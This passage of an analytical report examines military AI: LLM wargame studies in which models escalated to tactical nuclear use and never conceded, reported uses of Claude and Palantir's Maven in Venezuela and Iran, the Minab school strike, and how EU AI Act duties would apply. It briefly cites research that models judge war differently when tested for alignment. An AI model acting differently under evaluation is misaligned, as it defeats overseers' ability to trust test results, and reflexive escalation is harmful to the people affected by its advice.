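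No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing. Time pressure also seemed to matter, since GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The main weakness of these games is that no people played them for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules. The rules could matter because every game ended with a winner, and a model playing to win may avoid concessions that a real leader would make to prevent a war.

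In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people by giving a fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from 214 national security experts, and having older OpenAI models simulate such teams. The models and experts broadly agreed on many choices but differed on particular actions. These findings are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says the models were significantly more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, which suggests that a model is a poor substitute for a varied group of advisers.

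### Whether a game predicts real use

In the games, LLMs decide whether to go to war, a job that no army is known to have given them. In reported operations, people make that decision, while models summarise documents and help officers find targets. A model's choices in a game may not show how accurately it would summarise a field report or whether it would overlook a school when helping to find targets.

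Results also depend on the instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame with two simple, non-technical changes. This weakens the claim that LLMs are inherently aggressive, but a careless prompt could undo the improvement. Models may also behave differently when tested, as *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports for judgements about war.

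The escalation rates are therefore poor forecasts of what would happen in a real crisis. They are more useful for finding conditions that change a model's behaviour. Payne's results, for example, give a defence ministry good reason to test its own planning tool both with and without a deadline.

### Venezuela, Iran and Gaza

News reports said US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that military AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. The article gives Maduro as an example but does not explain what Claude contributed. The operation is therefore evidence that armed forces use LLMs, but not of how well the models work.

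US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, in the war against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said it helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

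Claude is only one part of Maven, and accounts of Claude's role conflict. Albergotti says Claude scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The first two accounts seem more reliable because they separate the model from the rest of the software, while The Decoder may have credited Claude with everything Maven produced. But the difference may be small in practice if officers regularly turn points of interest into targets.

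In Gaza, Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which are not language models, recommended people and buildings as targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that some of them spent about 20 seconds on each name. At that error rate, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of 37,000 people.

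The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check their account. If their account is accurate, a person's approval may become a formality when software produces names faster than people can investigate them. The same could happen with any recommendation tool, including one built on an LLM.

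### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian authorities reported at least 175 dead.

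The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base and was on the same block as buildings the navy used. Just Security calls those buildings a lawful target. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that US officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, and concludes that the military clearly failed to take all feasible precautions.

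Information that could have saved the school existed before the strike. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes satellite images that had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019. A letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), citing press reports, says the analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reportedly reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database.

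Anonymous sources also told CNN that automatic warnings had flagged the intelligence as out of date. According to Harici, two of them said that senior commanders ignored these warnings and that this contributed directly to the strike. A senior officer had to approve each target before it went on the strike list.

AI's role is much less certain. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists over many years, and argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. But in September, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the school site among its recommendations for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted those recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed for work on target lists from hours to minutes.

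Bloomberg also reported that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which it did not do for the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both details are taken secondhand from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article whose title overstates the evidence.

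The March and September accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and Maven may then have made it look more trustworthy by presenting it as a current recommendation. But if automatic warnings appeared, it is hard to see why staff would complain that Maven gave none. The warnings may have been in the database but not in Maven, or different officers may have seen different screens.

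Several facts that matter for judging AI's role are still unknown:

- whether Claude or another LLM summarised the file on the school
- what Maven showed the officers who approved the target, and how long they examined it
- whether they would have attacked the site anyway, using the old target list without Maven

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment. The Pentagon's investigators probably know more. They submitted a first version of their report in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. The Pentagon had not released the findings as of 26 November, O'Connor reports.

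### Faster work and fewer mistakes

Speed is the best-documented benefit of military AI. If Maven really cut hours of work to minutes, staff could react to a moving missile launcher before it disappeared, or spend the saved time checking targets. In Iran, commanders seem to have used much of that time to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Central Command had reportedly told Washington that its target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

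The evidence that AI reduces errors is weaker. Albergotti makes a plausible case that AI could have prevented the strike in Minab, since software can compare old and new satellite images of thousands of sites. Even an internet search might have helped, because the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

The changes made after the strike support this argument. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the main intelligence database. These checks seem to have been technically possible before the war. But neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published figures on how many mistakes the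 checks catch or how many false alarms they produce.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures concern objects in images and predate the newest models, so they are weak evidence of how well a current LLM summarises reports. They are still a reason to ask for new measurements before assuming that software makes fewer errors than staff.

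Human judgment without AI is also sometimes poor. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warns that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. Armies rarely get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask suppliers for them. Whether a tool reduces errors may therefore depend as much on what the army orders as on the model inside it.

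### What the high-risk duties would have changed

For the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to apply to a targeting tool like Maven, legislators would have had to end the military exemption, add the choice of targets to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and bring the postponed duties into force. Because the Act does not bind the US armed forces, Congress would also have needed to pass a similar law.

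The table is based on a hypothetical tool that takes possible targets from a database, ranks them and uses an LLM to summarise the file on each one. It applies four of the duties to two failures. The first is an outdated record, as in Minab. In the second, which is hypothetical, the file correctly says that a building is now a school, but the LLM leaves this out of its summary.

| Duty | The record is out of date | The LLM leaves out the school |
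|---|---|---|
| Accuracy testing | Could prevent the strike, but only if testers compare records with recent images | Would probably expose a frequent error but could miss a rare one |
| Human oversight | Makes little difference if officers see only the old record or ignore warnings | Could prevent the strike if an officer reads the original file |
| Logging | Would not prevent the strike, but would show which record and warnings officers saw | Would not prevent the strike, but would show that the summary and the file differed |
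| Incident reporting | Too late for this school, but could lead to a check of other records | Too late for this school, but could lead to a correction for every user |

Accuracy testing is the most likely of the four to have helped in Minab, but only if the testers had compared a sample of the database's records with what was on the ground. The tool would have passed a test of whether it reproduced the database correctly, because the database listed the site as military.

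Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites on a target list had become civilian. If testers checked 100 sites at random, the chance of missing all ten would be about 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. With a sample of 300, it would fall to about 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 3%. Finding even one outdated record would give the army a strong reason to check the whole list for others before a war. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not prescribe this kind of test, so its technical standards would have to.

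A duty of human oversight would probably have made no difference, because a senior officer already had to approve each target and officers could already reject Maven's recommendations. For some biometric systems, the Act requires two people to confirm a match, but in Minab two officers looking at the same old record might have agreed. A stricter rule could have blocked approval until someone had resolved the warning about outdated intelligence, but the Act has no such rule.

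Logs could settle the dispute over Maven's role, though they would not have saved the school. But the Pentagon may already have them, and the public would learn little from a requirement to keep logs unless outsiders could read the logs.

Incident reporting would also have come too late to protect this school. The Act would require a provider to report a death that its system may have caused, even indirectly, within ten days of learning of it. Palantir could have argued that bad data caused the deaths, not its software. An early report would still have been useful, because other records might have contained the same kind of error. Hudson objects that no rule requires the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. A pause could have prevented a second strike of this kind, but requiring one would go further than the Act's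 duty to report.

An analyst had noticed the changes at the school seven years before the strike, so reporting such doubts could have helped before anyone was killed. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would not have covered the analyst's note. A requirement to connect such notes to the targeting database might have helped more than any of the four duties in the table. In July the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for raising concerns about targets.

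Harm in an exempt field does not show that the exemption caused it. The outdated database, the speed of the campaign and the commanders' reported decision to ignore warnings could have led to the Minab strike even if Maven had met every requirement for a high-risk system.

Cuts to civilian protection may also have mattered more than the absence of an AI law. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but it ended the programme in 2025. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials say the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Some of them may have worked on it and so have an interest in defending it, but Bloomberg supports them on one important point by reporting that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site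 before the strike. Those specialists could have checked any target, whether or not AI had recommended it.
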